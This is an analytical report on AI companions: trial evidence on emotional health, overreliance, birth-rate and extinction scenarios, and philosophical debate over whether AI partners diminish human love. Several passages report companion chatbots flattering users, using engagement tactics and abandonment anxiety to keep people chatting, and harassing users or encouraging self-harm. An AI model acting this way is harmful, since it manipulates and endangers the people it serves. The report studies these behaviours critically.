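Kirk's trial rules out a large average effect of warmth on emotional health within four weeks, but not a loss of 0.04 standard deviations. If people lost that much every month, they would be almost half a standard deviation worse off after a year, which would take a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional health to about the 32nd. A benefit of the same size could also go undetected and build up over the year.

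Some harms may take longer than a month to appear. Your friends will probably keep inviting you out if you turn them down for a month, but many will have stopped if you do it for two years. A companion could also change what people expect from each other. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues which, according to its title, found that sycophantic AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". Zhao and colleagues also count it among the studies that found little change in psychological wellbeing. A user could therefore start to find other people tiresome well before feeling any worse.

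### Which steps towards harm have researchers measured?

Knox and colleagues describe how companions might cause harm, linking underlying causes to traits of the companion and those traits to harms. The causes include training for engagement, commercial incentives, and the fact that software doesn't age or die. The 18 traits include acting anxious about being abandoned. The harms range from lower emotional wellbeing and worse human relationships to death.

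They call a companion harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison means that if a jealous companion cuts someone off from their friends, the company can't excuse this by showing that the person would have been lonely with no companion.

One of the traits is that relationships with companions have no natural end. Friendships between people often fade when someone moves away or changes jobs, but a companion stays available for as long as the company runs it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who avoided their companion for about a day because they worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. Programming companions to die might not help, since many children were upset when their Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died. But some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner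 and left home, and the researchers suggest that companions could end relationships in a similarly happy way.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that every arrow on their map is a hypothesis, and their sources include science fiction. Experiments now support some of the arrows. Kirk's trial showed that a chatbot that seeks a relationship makes people more attached to it, and the experiments on training and goodbyes described earlier showed how some of the other traits could arise or keep people chatting. There is also fairly direct testimony about the effects of withdrawing a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* recounts that some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate shut down.

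The claim that attachment to AI worsens human relationships is still mostly conjecture. Kirk's participants became more attached to warm chatbots without becoming measurably lonelier. Zhao's participants saw more people when they gave up AI, but most of them had been using it for chores and had no obvious attachment to it. Attachment and the displacement of human contact may therefore be largely separate problems.

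*From Reliance to Overreliance* also looks for these problems in real conversations. Its taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and 35 harms that might arise from a relationship with an AI. The researchers collected 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people read each history and marked any examples they found. Histories that consisted only of role-play were left out, because a character's despair isn't evidence about the person writing it.

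The readers found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The first figure includes some mild behaviour. The most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, and asking a chatbot about its life as a spy could count as the second. Only five histories contained a remark that the user didn't need to talk to other people, and only one showed the user compulsively returning. The readers found one case each of displacement and divorce. Five histories accounted for 61% of the marked messages.

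The same researchers tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically. At least one setup detected 12 of them well enough to meet the researchers' standard, but it missed compulsive return and not needing other people every time. A regulator would probably most want to detect these two behaviours, but they were also the rarest, so the models had very few examples to find. Conversation histories are also poorly suited to detecting slow harm. Of the 63 people's histories with usable dates, half covered only a few hours or less.

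*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate of harmful behaviour in a much larger collection. Of 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts from a Reddit forum for Replika users, 29.3% contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm. These excerpts show that companions have behaved this way, but not how often an ordinary user encounters it, because users chose what to post and are more likely to post an insult than small talk. The excerpts also end in March 2023, before many of today's models existed.

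### Deaths and delusions

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* summarises her allegations that he became deeply attached to one of the company's characters, withdrew from his life offline and came to experience the chatbot as a romantic partner. The claim that the chatbot helped cause his death is also an allegation, and even a full transcript might not settle whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

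Some users claim the opposite, that a companion eased their suicidal thoughts. This is just as hard to check, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the companion.

Trials can't settle this either, because suicide is too rare. Suppose a companion caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. In a month-long trial the size of Kirk's, you would expect about 0.002 extra deaths, so the researchers would almost certainly see none. Among 100 million users, the same risk would mean 1,000 extra deaths a year.

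Delusions raise a similar problem. A sycophantic companion could plausibly strengthen a delusion, but someone who is becoming psychotic may also turn to a chatbot because friends have started to argue with them. In that case the delusion would come first, although the chatbot could still make it worse. None of the trials above was designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

### From individual users to a whole population

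Small average effects can matter when they reach many people. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that the loneliest 5% of people are in serious trouble. Giving up AI made Zhao's participants 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. If everyone became lonelier by that amount, about 6.1% would be at least as lonely as those in serious trouble now. In a country with 100 million adults, that is 1.1 million more people in serious trouble, which would be a major public health problem but nowhere near a catastrophe as this report defines it.

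This calculation assumes that an effect stays the same size when everyone is exposed to it, which may be wrong. If a woman talks to her companion instead of phoning her brother, he loses a conversation too, and a trial that measures only her loneliness won't measure his loss. Zhao's participants could also turn to friends and colleagues when they gave up AI. Someone who gave up a companion in a town where everyone else had one might find that nobody wanted to talk.

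Widespread use could also help people who don't have an AI companion. A man who has already complained about his boss to a chatbot may be better company at dinner. Carers might get some rest if the person they look after could also talk to a companion. Trials that measure only individual users miss these benefits, just as they miss the loss to a brother whom a user stops calling.

The trial participants were also mainly British and American adults, most of whom had learned to make friends before chatbots could hold a conversation. The results may not apply to teenagers, who use companions more and have had less practice with people. So far, researchers haven't found users abandoning human company on the scale needed to threaten birth rates or the survival of human friendship, but they have only studied people who still had human company available.

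## Could AI partners reduce births enough to endanger humanity?

In 2023 Roman Leventov, who writes about AI risk, argued that AI partners would lower birth rates. He reasoned that companies would make AI partners so appealing that many people would fall in love with them. Some young people would then stop looking for a human partner, so fewer of them would end up in committed couples. Because couples have most of the world's children, births would fall.

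Leventov gives the example of a man between 16 and 25 who can't find a girlfriend, perhaps because of acne or a few early failures. He tries an AI girlfriend because his friends say it is more fun than porn, and he stops looking for a human one. After a year he feels that he is missing out on real life and stops using it. When he starts dating, women seem less attentive and less beautiful than the AI, and he has no success for years. AI partners have improved by then, so he goes back to one and is fairly happy, though sad that he won't have children.

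Leventov didn't expect every young man to end up like this, but he thought enough would, because people had already fallen in love with the much cruder chatbots of the time and often fall in love with each other through messages and calls alone. He also thought defenders of AI romance should have to show that such cases would be rare, so he wanted to keep most people under 30 off romance apps.

He was about 75% confident that the rapid, unregulated growth of AI partners would damage society about as much as unregulated social media had. That figure is not the chance of a population collapse. A commenter on a different AI scenario gave about a 70% chance of a population crash far worse than demographers currently project, though not of extinction. That estimate assumed that the rest of the scenario came true, and it covered extremely addictive AI-generated video as well as AI partners. Both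 numbers are personal judgements rather than results from a model of births.

The second step is the weakest. People who replied to Leventov pointed out that someone can have both an AI partner and a human one, and Leventov himself cited Replika's statement that 42% of its users were married or in a relationship. People who delay finding a human partner can also still have children later, so a man who spends his early twenties with an AI girlfriend could become a father at 32.

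### Would human partners seem worse by comparison?

Another essayist claimed that intimate conversations between people will "pale in comparison" to conversations with an AI partner. The essayist gave three reasons: human behaviour follows simpler patterns than people think, and language models can learn them; software is always available, never gets impatient and forgets nothing; and an AI partner will eventually have more information about its user than any person does. The essayist supported the first reason with the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' words into questions. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults who date AI companions, recounts that people confided in ELIZA as if it understood them.

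Some survey evidence supports the essayist. Many regular users of AI partners told Willoughby and colleagues that they wished their human partner behaved more like the AI (50% in the report's summary, 60% in its main text). But people in Kirk's month-long trial found warm chatbots less engaging over time, which you wouldn't expect if chatbots were about to make human conversation seem dull.

The essayist nevertheless doubts that AI partners will cause a demographic crisis anywhere. This can be consistent with even the essay's worst scenario, in which people still have human partners but feel, whenever they talk to them, that the AI would have understood better. These couples might be sadder than couples today but have just as many children.

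### Did Leventov's forecast come true?

Leventov expected that within two or three years, by 2026 at the latest, AI partners would have realistic faces and voices, remember a user's troubles for weeks, and handle emotional conversation as well as people do. He was less sure about longer videos, live video calls, and partners that could notice the user getting bored and do something about it.

Much of what the first list describes already exists. Willoughby and colleagues describe companions that send pictures or videos on request and take voice calls. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites research on companions that propose marriage or simulate pregnancy. It is harder to judge whether companions match people in emotional intelligence, since a chatbot can be very good at comforting someone and still be bad at recognizing when they should stop chatting and sleep.

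He wrongly expected people to find AI partners through romance companies that trained their own specialised models. Among the people Willoughby and colleagues surveyed, the most common platform was ChatGPT. His technical forecast was fairly good overall, but that is weak evidence for his social forecast, because companies can build everything on the list without users giving up on human partners.

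### Birth rates are already falling

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run without migration. The rate has to be slightly above 2 because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born.

Global fertility may have just fallen below the replacement rate, the level needed to keep the population stable. In a paper covered by Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman. They put the replacement rate for the whole world at 2.20, since more children die young in some countries. The UN estimates fertility at 2.23, and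 the economists accept that the gap is within measurement error. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026), the UN already counts 131 of 237 countries and areas below 2.1.

AI partners can't have caused much of the decline in births so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found falling long-term trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, using data that end in 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. The part of the trend that countries share has been falling since 1978. The economists considered housing costs, economic insecurity, smartphones and several other explanations, but none seemed large enough by itself. They suggest that modern life has made large families more expensive and reduced the disadvantages of childlessness,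 though they call this speculative. AI partners would fit this explanation because they could ease loneliness, which is one of the disadvantages of living without a family.

### Do people with AI partners date or marry less?

No study reviewed here shows that AI partners cause people to date less, marry less or have fewer children. Several show that users of AI partners differ from other people, but those differences could have existed before they started using AI partners.

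The most detailed evidence comes from Willoughby and colleagues, who surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. About 9% often chatted and role-played romantically or sexually with an AI. After adjustment for age, education, religious attendance and a few other factors, these people had a 28.2% chance of being in a highly stable relationship, compared with 42.4% for everyone else. Their report calls this a 46% lower likelihood, but that figure is the difference in odds. The probability was still a third lower.

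Frequent users also reported worse communication with their human partners, but they were more satisfied with their relationships, mainly with physical intimacy, and reported slightly more sex. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether AI partners make relationships less stable or people in unstable relationships look for AI partners. A bigger problem for testing Leventov's argument is that the survey included only people who already had a human partner, so it excluded anyone who had given up dating for an AI.

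Dolan (2025), in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?*, describes a Chinese survey on attitudes to marriage. All 503 respondents had romanced virtual characters in the past year, many of them in dating games. People who felt emotionally fulfilled by the character, or felt that the relationship was real, were less interested in marrying. People who felt happy and competent during the romance viewed marriage more favourably. So these romances might discourage some people from marrying and give others confidence. The researchers recruited through players' own contacts and questioned everyone only once, so people who already didn't want to marry may have been more drawn to the games.

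That would fit earlier research, cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, in which people turned to AI partners mainly because of loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships.

The closest thing to causal evidence is a randomised trial, cited in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which found that investing in an AI relationship takes time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. This supports an early step of the argument but does not show that AI relationships reduce marriage or births. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a review of AI and mental health, describes research on romantic chatbots as at an early stage and reliant on observational data.

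### How quickly could the population shrink?

As an illustration, suppose fertility everywhere settles at 1.6, about the present rate in North America. Each generation is then 0.76 times the size of the one before (1.6 ÷ 2.1). Now suppose that in every generation 20% of the people who would have become parents choose AI partners and have no children, while everyone else has as many as before. Fertility falls to 1.28, and each generation is 0.61 times the size of the one before.

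Starting from 8 billion, the population would fall to 1 million in about 33 generations without AI partners and about 18 with them. At 30 years per generation, that is roughly 1,000 years and 540 years. AI partners nearly halve the time, but the population would shrink even without them. If fertility instead stayed at the world's current 2.19, the population would barely shrink without AI partners, and the same 20% reduction in births would cause almost all of the decline.

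Nobody knows whether 20% is realistic, and Leventov gave no figure. The Institute for Family Studies, one of the two institutes behind Willoughby's survey, found that one in four young American adults thought AI partners could replace real-life romance, but only 1% had an AI friend. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reported that almost half of young adults in six large economies expected AI romance to make people happier over the next decade. People who approve of AI romance, or even try it, can still want children. But a fertility rate of 1.28 isn't extreme, since Thailand's was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01.

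Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, makes a similar calculation that doesn't involve AI partners. If global fertility settles at 1.35, the population falls to 1 million in 2700. At 0.6, it falls to 1 million in 2327. The paper is careless in places (the population reaches about 10 million by 2500 in the text, but in 2549 in the table), but the pace of decline is about what you'd expect from those rates. Dougan concludes that extinction is the only plausible outcome.

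That conclusion depends on everyone behaving like the average for centuries. Suppose instead that 5% of people resist AI partners, have three children each, and pass both habits on to all their children. The other 95% still have 1.28 children each.

| Generations from now | Resistant group (billions) | Everyone else (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 7.60 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.82 | 3.64 |
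| 4 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 3.40 | 0.39 | 3.79 |
| 8 | 6.94 | 0.14 | 7.08 |

The population passes 8 billion again partway through the ninth generation, about 250 years from now, and by then nearly everyone is descended from the resistant 5%. Without AI partners, the low point would be 4.2 billion instead of 2.7 billion.

Losing two-thirds of the population in 120 years would be an enormous change, even though people could recover from it. Nobody in this example has to die early, so whether it would be a catastrophe depends on whether you think people who never exist have lost anything, and on how badly the old would fare with so few young people to look after them.

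### Would people who want families take over?

Selection in favor of people who want children is a good reason to doubt that AI partners could cause extinction just by reducing births. The people who are most easily satisfied without children leave the fewest descendants, so a larger share of each new generation comes from families that wanted children. This can happen even if nobody notices the problem or agrees on a solution.

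But the calculation assumes that no child of the resistant group ever leaves it. If women in the group have three children each and nobody joins from outside, the group will shrink unless at least 70% of the children keep their parents' habits, because replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman. Some religious communities, such as the Amish, have had large families and kept most of their children for generations. But Fernández-Villaverde has observed that fertility is falling among people of many religious backgrounds, in both conservative and liberal societies, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper.

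Selection acts once a generation, while a company can release a more appealing companion every few months, so a family tradition that protects children from the AI partners of 2026 may not protect their grandchildren from those of 2080. For humanity to die out, though, AI partners would have to attract nearly every group in every country for centuries, which seems much harder than attracting a fifth of young people.

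The same objection applies to a more ambitious theory, the emode hypothesis. Big Think's *How the pursuit of pleasure could doom all intelligent life* defines an emode as any tool, method or mechanism that a person uses to alter their emotional state. Evolution made sex, romance and caring for children feel good because these feelings led our ancestors to reproduce. Contraception, pets, vibrators and AI chatbots now let people have some of the same feelings without having children. The essay grants that "no single emode has a decisive effect on birth rates", but argues that together they make a childless life emotionally satisfying.

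The essay then uses this to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere when the universe has so many planets. It argues that if only creatures with feelings can develop technology, every technological species will learn to please itself, lose interest in reproducing and die out contentedly. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a similar argument in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), where he suggested that aliens get addicted to computer games rather than blow themselves up.

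The hypothesis is a plausible explanation of why some people have fewer children, but it is much weaker as a law about all intelligent life, because a species could survive if just one resistant group kept having children. It is also hard to test because the definition of emodes is broad enough to include meditation and prayer, and people have prayed for thousands of years while continuing to have children. A test would require saying in advance which emodes lower births and by how much, and the essay doesn't do this.

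### Could people have children without romance?

One reply to Leventov questioned whether births depend on romance. In some periods, people married mainly to have children, and today some friends raise a child together without being a couple. The commenter knew at least two such pairs. These parents might provide more stable homes, since each could be happy with an AI partner and they would have no marriage to break up.

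Co-parenting with a friend could slow the decline but probably not reverse it. If half of the people who opt out in the example had children this way, and had as many as other parents do, fertility would rise from 1.28 to 1.44, and the fall to 1 million would take about 24 generations instead of 18. Even if all of them did, fertility would only return to 1.6. Two friends would also have to find each other, agree on where to live, and keep cooperating for 18 years. If AI partners make people less willing to put up with each other, they could discourage co-parenting as much as marriage.

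### Would governments step in?

China may already have restricted AI companions out of concern about births. Its rules on humanlike companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and ThePrint reports that the biggest AI apps removed users' AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Wall Street Journal that regulators worry that people's attachments to chatbots "could take them out of the marriage market". *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) also connects the rules to China's record-low birth rate.

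But the birth rate may not be the main motive. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune (2026) that China has a tradition of regulating potential problems in advance, citing young Americans who died by suicide after using AI companions. In China, AI romance has appealed especially to women, unlike in Leventov's example. An opinion piece in Mint, *Beijing wants women to give up AI bots as boyfriends*, argues that inequality between men and women stands in the way of the government's hopes. A woman who avoids marriage because she expects to do most of the housework won't necessarily change her mind if she loses her AI boyfriend.

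We can't yet tell whether the rules will affect births. A couple who met the day after the rules took effect could hardly have a baby before April 2027. Even after that, the effect will be hard to isolate, because births in China were already falling for other reasons and the rules applied to the whole country at once, leaving no region without the rules for comparison.

Dougan doubts that any policy would work, since China has offered people money to have children without success. Dougan also claims that no advanced economy has ever reversed falling fertility, which is too strong, because births rose for years in several rich countries during the baby boom after the Second World War. But governments didn't know how to produce that boom on demand, so it is only modest comfort.

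### Would far more capable AI arrive first?

Even in the pessimistic example, the population takes centuries to fall to 1 million, whereas AI has changed enormously in the last five years. Another person who replied to Leventov suggested that companions may be a brief stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The superintelligence would then determine how people lived. It could presumably help people who wanted families to have them if its goals were good for humanity, but otherwise it would be a much greater danger than a low birth rate.

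This argument seems right about extinction through falling births. Extinction would require companions to keep improving for hundreds of years while nothing else about AI changes how people live, and it is hard to see why that would happen. The argument is less reassuring about the next few decades, when AI partners could leave many people without the families they wanted and make ageing societies even older.

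Better AI could also make the decline harder to reverse. Dougan argues that machines would do the work and keep life comfortable, so people would never face the hardships, such as hospitals with no staff, that might otherwise lead them to have more children. If anyone who felt lonely could also have an AI partner, people would have even less reason to change course.

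## Would a world of contented people with AI partners be worse?

In the world this section considers, every adult has an AI partner, nobody is lonely, and no company is tricking anyone. Births hold steady, perhaps because people raise children with friends. Some people would call this a success, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued long before anyone could build such a partner that it would be a serious loss.

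Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) starts from a joke in an online chat that most people would be better off living in a volcano lair with catgirls. Yudkowsky partly agrees, because he thinks any serious plan for the future should be at least that much fun. He objects only to the catgirls, his term for romantic partners of either sex that have no feelings or experiences.

### Yudkowsky's argument

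His first premise is that romance is among the most complicated things people do. People underestimate this because their brains do most of the work unconsciously. Love draws on skills that people otherwise use separately, such as being kind to family, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies. It also involves sympathy, such as smiling or wincing when your partner does.

The second premise is that romance needs another mind. Yudkowsky argues that romance with a partner that has no mind is a single-player game. If everyone switched to such partners, he thinks, people would lose the most complex activity they enjoy and get its pleasure from something simpler, which would make human life worse. In his view, losing even one major value could reduce human existence to "sterile simplicity".

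One commenter thought parenting and politics were both more complicated than romance. If so, romance isn't the peak of human complexity, but losing it could still be a great loss. A bigger problem is that complexity doesn't by itself make something valuable. Tax law is complicated, but simplifying it wouldn't be a loss. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that enjoyment is worth more when it comes from two people mattering to each other than when it comes from something simple, which no experiment could establish.

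He also suggests such a world might come about because men and women evolved with conflicting interests in reproduction, so most of them aren't what the other sex would most like. For example, men and women differ in how often they want sex. He imagines men retreating to artificial women and women to artificial men until the sexes have nothing to do with each other, perhaps living in opposite parts of the galaxy. One commenter doubted that women would choose artificial men, because he thought women mainly wanted a partner with money and status. The popularity of AI boyfriends among Chinese women counts against his view.

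Yudkowsky calls this separation "kind of sad" and would rather change both sexes slightly so that they suit each other better. But he admits he can't argue that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind anyone who doesn't share it, so his essay doesn't justify forcing others to avoid such a world.

### How could a sad outcome become an existential one?

An existential catastrophe would require nearly everyone to give up human partners. Yudkowsky measures the loss by the most complex thing people do, and that measure wouldn't fall if 90% of people chose AI partners while 10% still fell in love with each other. The total amount of human love would fall by 90%, which is an enormous loss, but the remaining 10% could grow again. Occasional use might do very little harm. One commenter in a happy relationship compared it to watching some porn on the side.

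The change would also have to be permanent, and boredom makes that less likely. Yudkowsky had a friend who wanted to spend a million years with catgirls. When Yudkowsky told him he would get bored, the friend said he would modify his brain so that he didn't, which horrified Yudkowsky. Within two years the friend had lost interest in the idea. Kirk's participants also found warm chatbots less engaging over time. Bored users might go back to each other, unless developers keep companions endlessly interesting or people edit boredom out of their brains.

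But someone who gets bored with an AI partner also has to find another person who is looking. In a town of 20,000 adults where one in 1,000 wants a human partner, there would be only 20 candidates across all ages and tastes, and none would have much practice at human relationships. Some people might not realise that a relationship with a person would be any different. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, cited in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), expects people to gradually stop distinguishing real relationships from simulated ones.

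AI partners also probably wouldn't make everyone content. *The AI Amplifier Effect*, based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same systems intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in, helping some people and harming others. Thirty interviews can't show how common each outcome is. But if AI partners do work this way, a world full of them would include many unhappy people with a reason to leave theirs.

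### Is contentment enough?

Even if everyone switched to AI partners and nobody went back, this would be a catastrophe only if something besides contentment matters. Suppose Ana has lived with an AI partner for 30 years. She is happy, she knows the AI has no experiences, and she doesn't want a human partner. Beth is exactly as happy, and her husband loves her. Is Ana's life going worse than Beth's?

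Hedonists would say no, because they think wellbeing consists of happiness. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that helps people flourish, describes happiness in this sense as pleasure, positive emotions, satisfaction with life and the absence of suffering. Nick Bostrom takes the hedonist view seriously without fully accepting it. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview about his book *Deep Utopia*, he said that pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they could try the pleasures that future technology might offer.

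The usual objection to hedonism is the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while your body floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want more than experiences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have wellbeing of their own, treats this as an argument for either desire theories or objective-list theories, hedonism's two main rivals. But Ana, unlike someone in the machine, has real friends and a real job, and she isn't mistaken about what her partner is.

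Desire theories hold that your life goes well if you get what you want. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a description of this as the dominant account among economists and philosophers over the last century or so. Ana gets what she wants, though she wouldn't have if she had wanted someone to love her, however loved she felt. *AI Wellbeing* also describes the philosopher Chris Heathwood's argument that satisfying a desire benefits you only if you are genuinely attracted to what you desire, not merely disposed to pursue it. On that view, someone who compulsively opens a companion app that no longer appeals to them gains nothing from it.

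Ana's grandchildren might grow up among AI partners and never want a human one. Desire theories imply that they would not be worse off for lacking one, because they would have lost nothing they wanted. Bostrom wondered whether the preference for time with real people is partly a generational hang-up. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the worry to an early farmer's fear that grain stores would destroy respect for hunted animals. The commenter thought the farmer would have been right that something was ending, but that few people now would give up cheap food to get it back.

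Objective-list theories say that some things are good for you whether or not you want or enjoy them. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021) say in *The Technological Future of Love* that love is often on the list. They describe three common ideas about love: that lovers are a good match, see each other as irreplaceable, and stay committed through hard times. Ana's AI might match her better than any person could, but it doesn't value her at all, and its developer can copy it. Nyholm and colleagues mention the film *Her*, in which a man is badly hurt to learn that the operating system he loves has similar relationships with thousands of other people. Commitment also means less if the partner can't leave.

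An objective-list theorist can therefore say that Ana is missing something important, but it is much harder to say how important. *AI Wellbeing* notes that objective-list theories struggle to explain how much each good counts. This matters because an existential catastrophe requires a drastic loss. If love is one good out of ten, and people like Ana have the other nine and are happier than most people today, their world might still be better than ours. Losing love would be drastic only if love counted for far more than the other goods, or if the other goods depended on it.

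*Positive Alignment* adds perfectionist theories, which say that a good life consists of using human capacities well. Ana's life probably fares worst by this standard, because she may never have to be patient with her partner or compromise. The young adults interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) liked AI partners for this reason, saying that an AI makes no emotional demands, doesn't interfere and leaves the user in control. A perfectionist might be less worried if Ana had to practice patience and compromise with someone else, such as a difficult sister.

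*Positive Alignment* recommends combining the theories, since virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, and achieving those goals makes them satisfied and happy. That seems sensible for designers, but Ana's case is hard because she is satisfied and happy without mutual love. People who can't decide between the theories still have a reason to preserve human love, because people in a society that has preserved it can still change their minds later. A convinced hedonist could reply that waiting makes billions of people less happy than they could be.

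### Purpose when machines can do everything

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* gives Yudkowsky some unexpected support. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, the book describes a world where AI does almost everything better than people can, including the things people do to improve themselves. Nanobots keep people fit while they sleep, and brain editing replaces studying. Bostrom asks what people in that world would live for.

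One of Bostrom's answers is that people can set themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do. Another is that they can care about someone who wants them to do a particular thing themselves. If a friend wants you to write their wedding speech, a better speech written by a machine doesn't give them what they wanted. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he called relationships one of the more plausible places where purpose might survive.

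These purposes exist only if the other person really wants something. An AI partner without a mind doesn't want anything, so if everyone had one, the world would lose one of the few kinds of purpose that machines hadn't already removed. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, criticizes his artificial way of creating such purposes as gimmicky. In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a real reason to go. People who love each other already give each other such reasons without arranging it.

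Bostrom also told Bi that something would be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if it did the job better and nobody noticed, because a relationship between two particular people would have ended. This is a good reason not to replace a husband with a machine, but it doesn't apply to Ana, who never had a husband.

Bostrom remains optimistic. He thinks intense pleasure and the appreciation of beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, and that people might find meaning by loving what is good even if they can't add to it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other. Unless we know how to weigh them, we can't tell whether a world of AI partners would be worse overall or only in one respect.

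### Could an AI partner be more demanding than a human one?

A commenter called Steppenwolf thought Yudkowsky was imagining AI partners that offered too little challenge. A chess program has no feelings, but it plays to win, and the world's best player might find it more interesting to play than any person. Developers could likewise design a partner to surprise you, argue with you and expect more of you than a person would. Human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so the partner that would be best for you might not be humanlike at all. Steppenwolf accepted that having a human partner might be worth a huge sacrifice, but wanted Yudkowsky to admit how large the sacrifice could be.

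This is a good answer to the claim that an AI partner must make life simpler, and Yudkowsky didn't really defend that claim in his reply. He said that if you sympathise with a partner that has no feelings, you are either deceiving yourself or changing what you value. He added that you also lose a real person's sympathy and the closer bonds that technology might one day allow, such as telepathy between lovers. His argument then depends less on how complicated romance is than on whether the partner has feelings.

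Some of the pleasures of romance don't seem to require a partner who has feelings. Banter can be funny whoever produces it, just as a chess game can be good whoever plays it. But a partner without feelings can't forgive you for forgetting their birthday, because you didn't hurt them.

People who love AI partners don't have to be deceiving themselves. In a thesis on robot friendship, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from those who only make believe that it is, as part of an imaginative game. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 active users of conversational AI into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. They found that users could reach deep companionship without attributing a mind to the AI. The more bonded groups felt that more of their need for connection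 was met, but group membership was only weakly related to loneliness. The data covered existing users at a single point in time, so they can't show that the bond caused either result. The findings do suggest that many people would not be deceiving themselves, though Yudkowsky could still say that their values had changed.

Even a demanding AI partner might make demands only to please its user. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* is about life with AGI, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, and predicts that AIs will become better friends and partners than people. One reader objected that if a company trained an AI to seem independent because users liked that, the AI would be less independent, since its refusals would also exist to please them. The essay's author replied that many people dislike inauthentic friendships, so companies would have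 a reason to build AIs that really were independent. The reader doubted that people with human friends would ask for this, or that companies would know how to train it.

So far, the interviews in *The Real Her?* support the reader's view, because those young adults liked partners that asked for nothing. But people pay for very difficult computer games, so some might want a difficult partner. And people still play chess against each other decades after a program beat the world champion, so a superior artificial opponent doesn't automatically replace human ones.

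### When the alternative is nobody

Comparing Ana with Beth assumes that Ana could have had a husband who loved her. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters asked whether a lover without feelings or involuntary celibacy was better for people who can't find anyone. Someone answered that both were pretty bad, though celibacy might be worse. A third person said only someone who had never faced the choice could think the difference was small.

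Some people will be without a partner whatever they do, which is a strong argument for letting them have AI partners. In a town with 110 straight men and 100 straight women, if people pair off in couples, at least ten men will be without a partner, however charming they are. An AI partner doesn't take mutual love away from those men, because they had none to lose. Even someone who considers love the highest good should want them to have whatever comfort is available, as long as it doesn't stop them from meeting someone later.

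But the number of people without an alternative depends partly on how many others choose AI. If 20 of the women take AI partners, 30 men are left alone, 20 of whom would otherwise have had a partner. Each of those men could truthfully say that his only alternative to an AI partner is being alone. If this continued, the argument could justify every step towards a world that almost nobody would have chosen at the start.

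### A new kind of relationship

AI partners could also be good in themselves, as an addition to human love. The philosopher John Danaher goes furthest, arguing in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* that robots can plausibly meet the classic ideal of virtue friendship, in which friends value each other's character and wish each other well for their own sake. Even if they can't, he thinks robots could complement human friendships.

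Danaher relies on ethical behaviourism, his term for the view that behaviour is sufficient evidence of what kind of relationship we have with another being. We can't see into our friends' minds either, so if a robot consistently acted like a friend, we would have the same kind of evidence for its friendship as we have for theirs. The status-games essay similarly asks whether you would stop caring about your closest friend if you discovered he had been a robot all along. But behaviour is weaker evidence when developers have trained a chatbot to sound caring. One reader of that essay compared this to learning that a friend is a psychopath who only simulates emotion, and added that an update could change an AI completely overnight.

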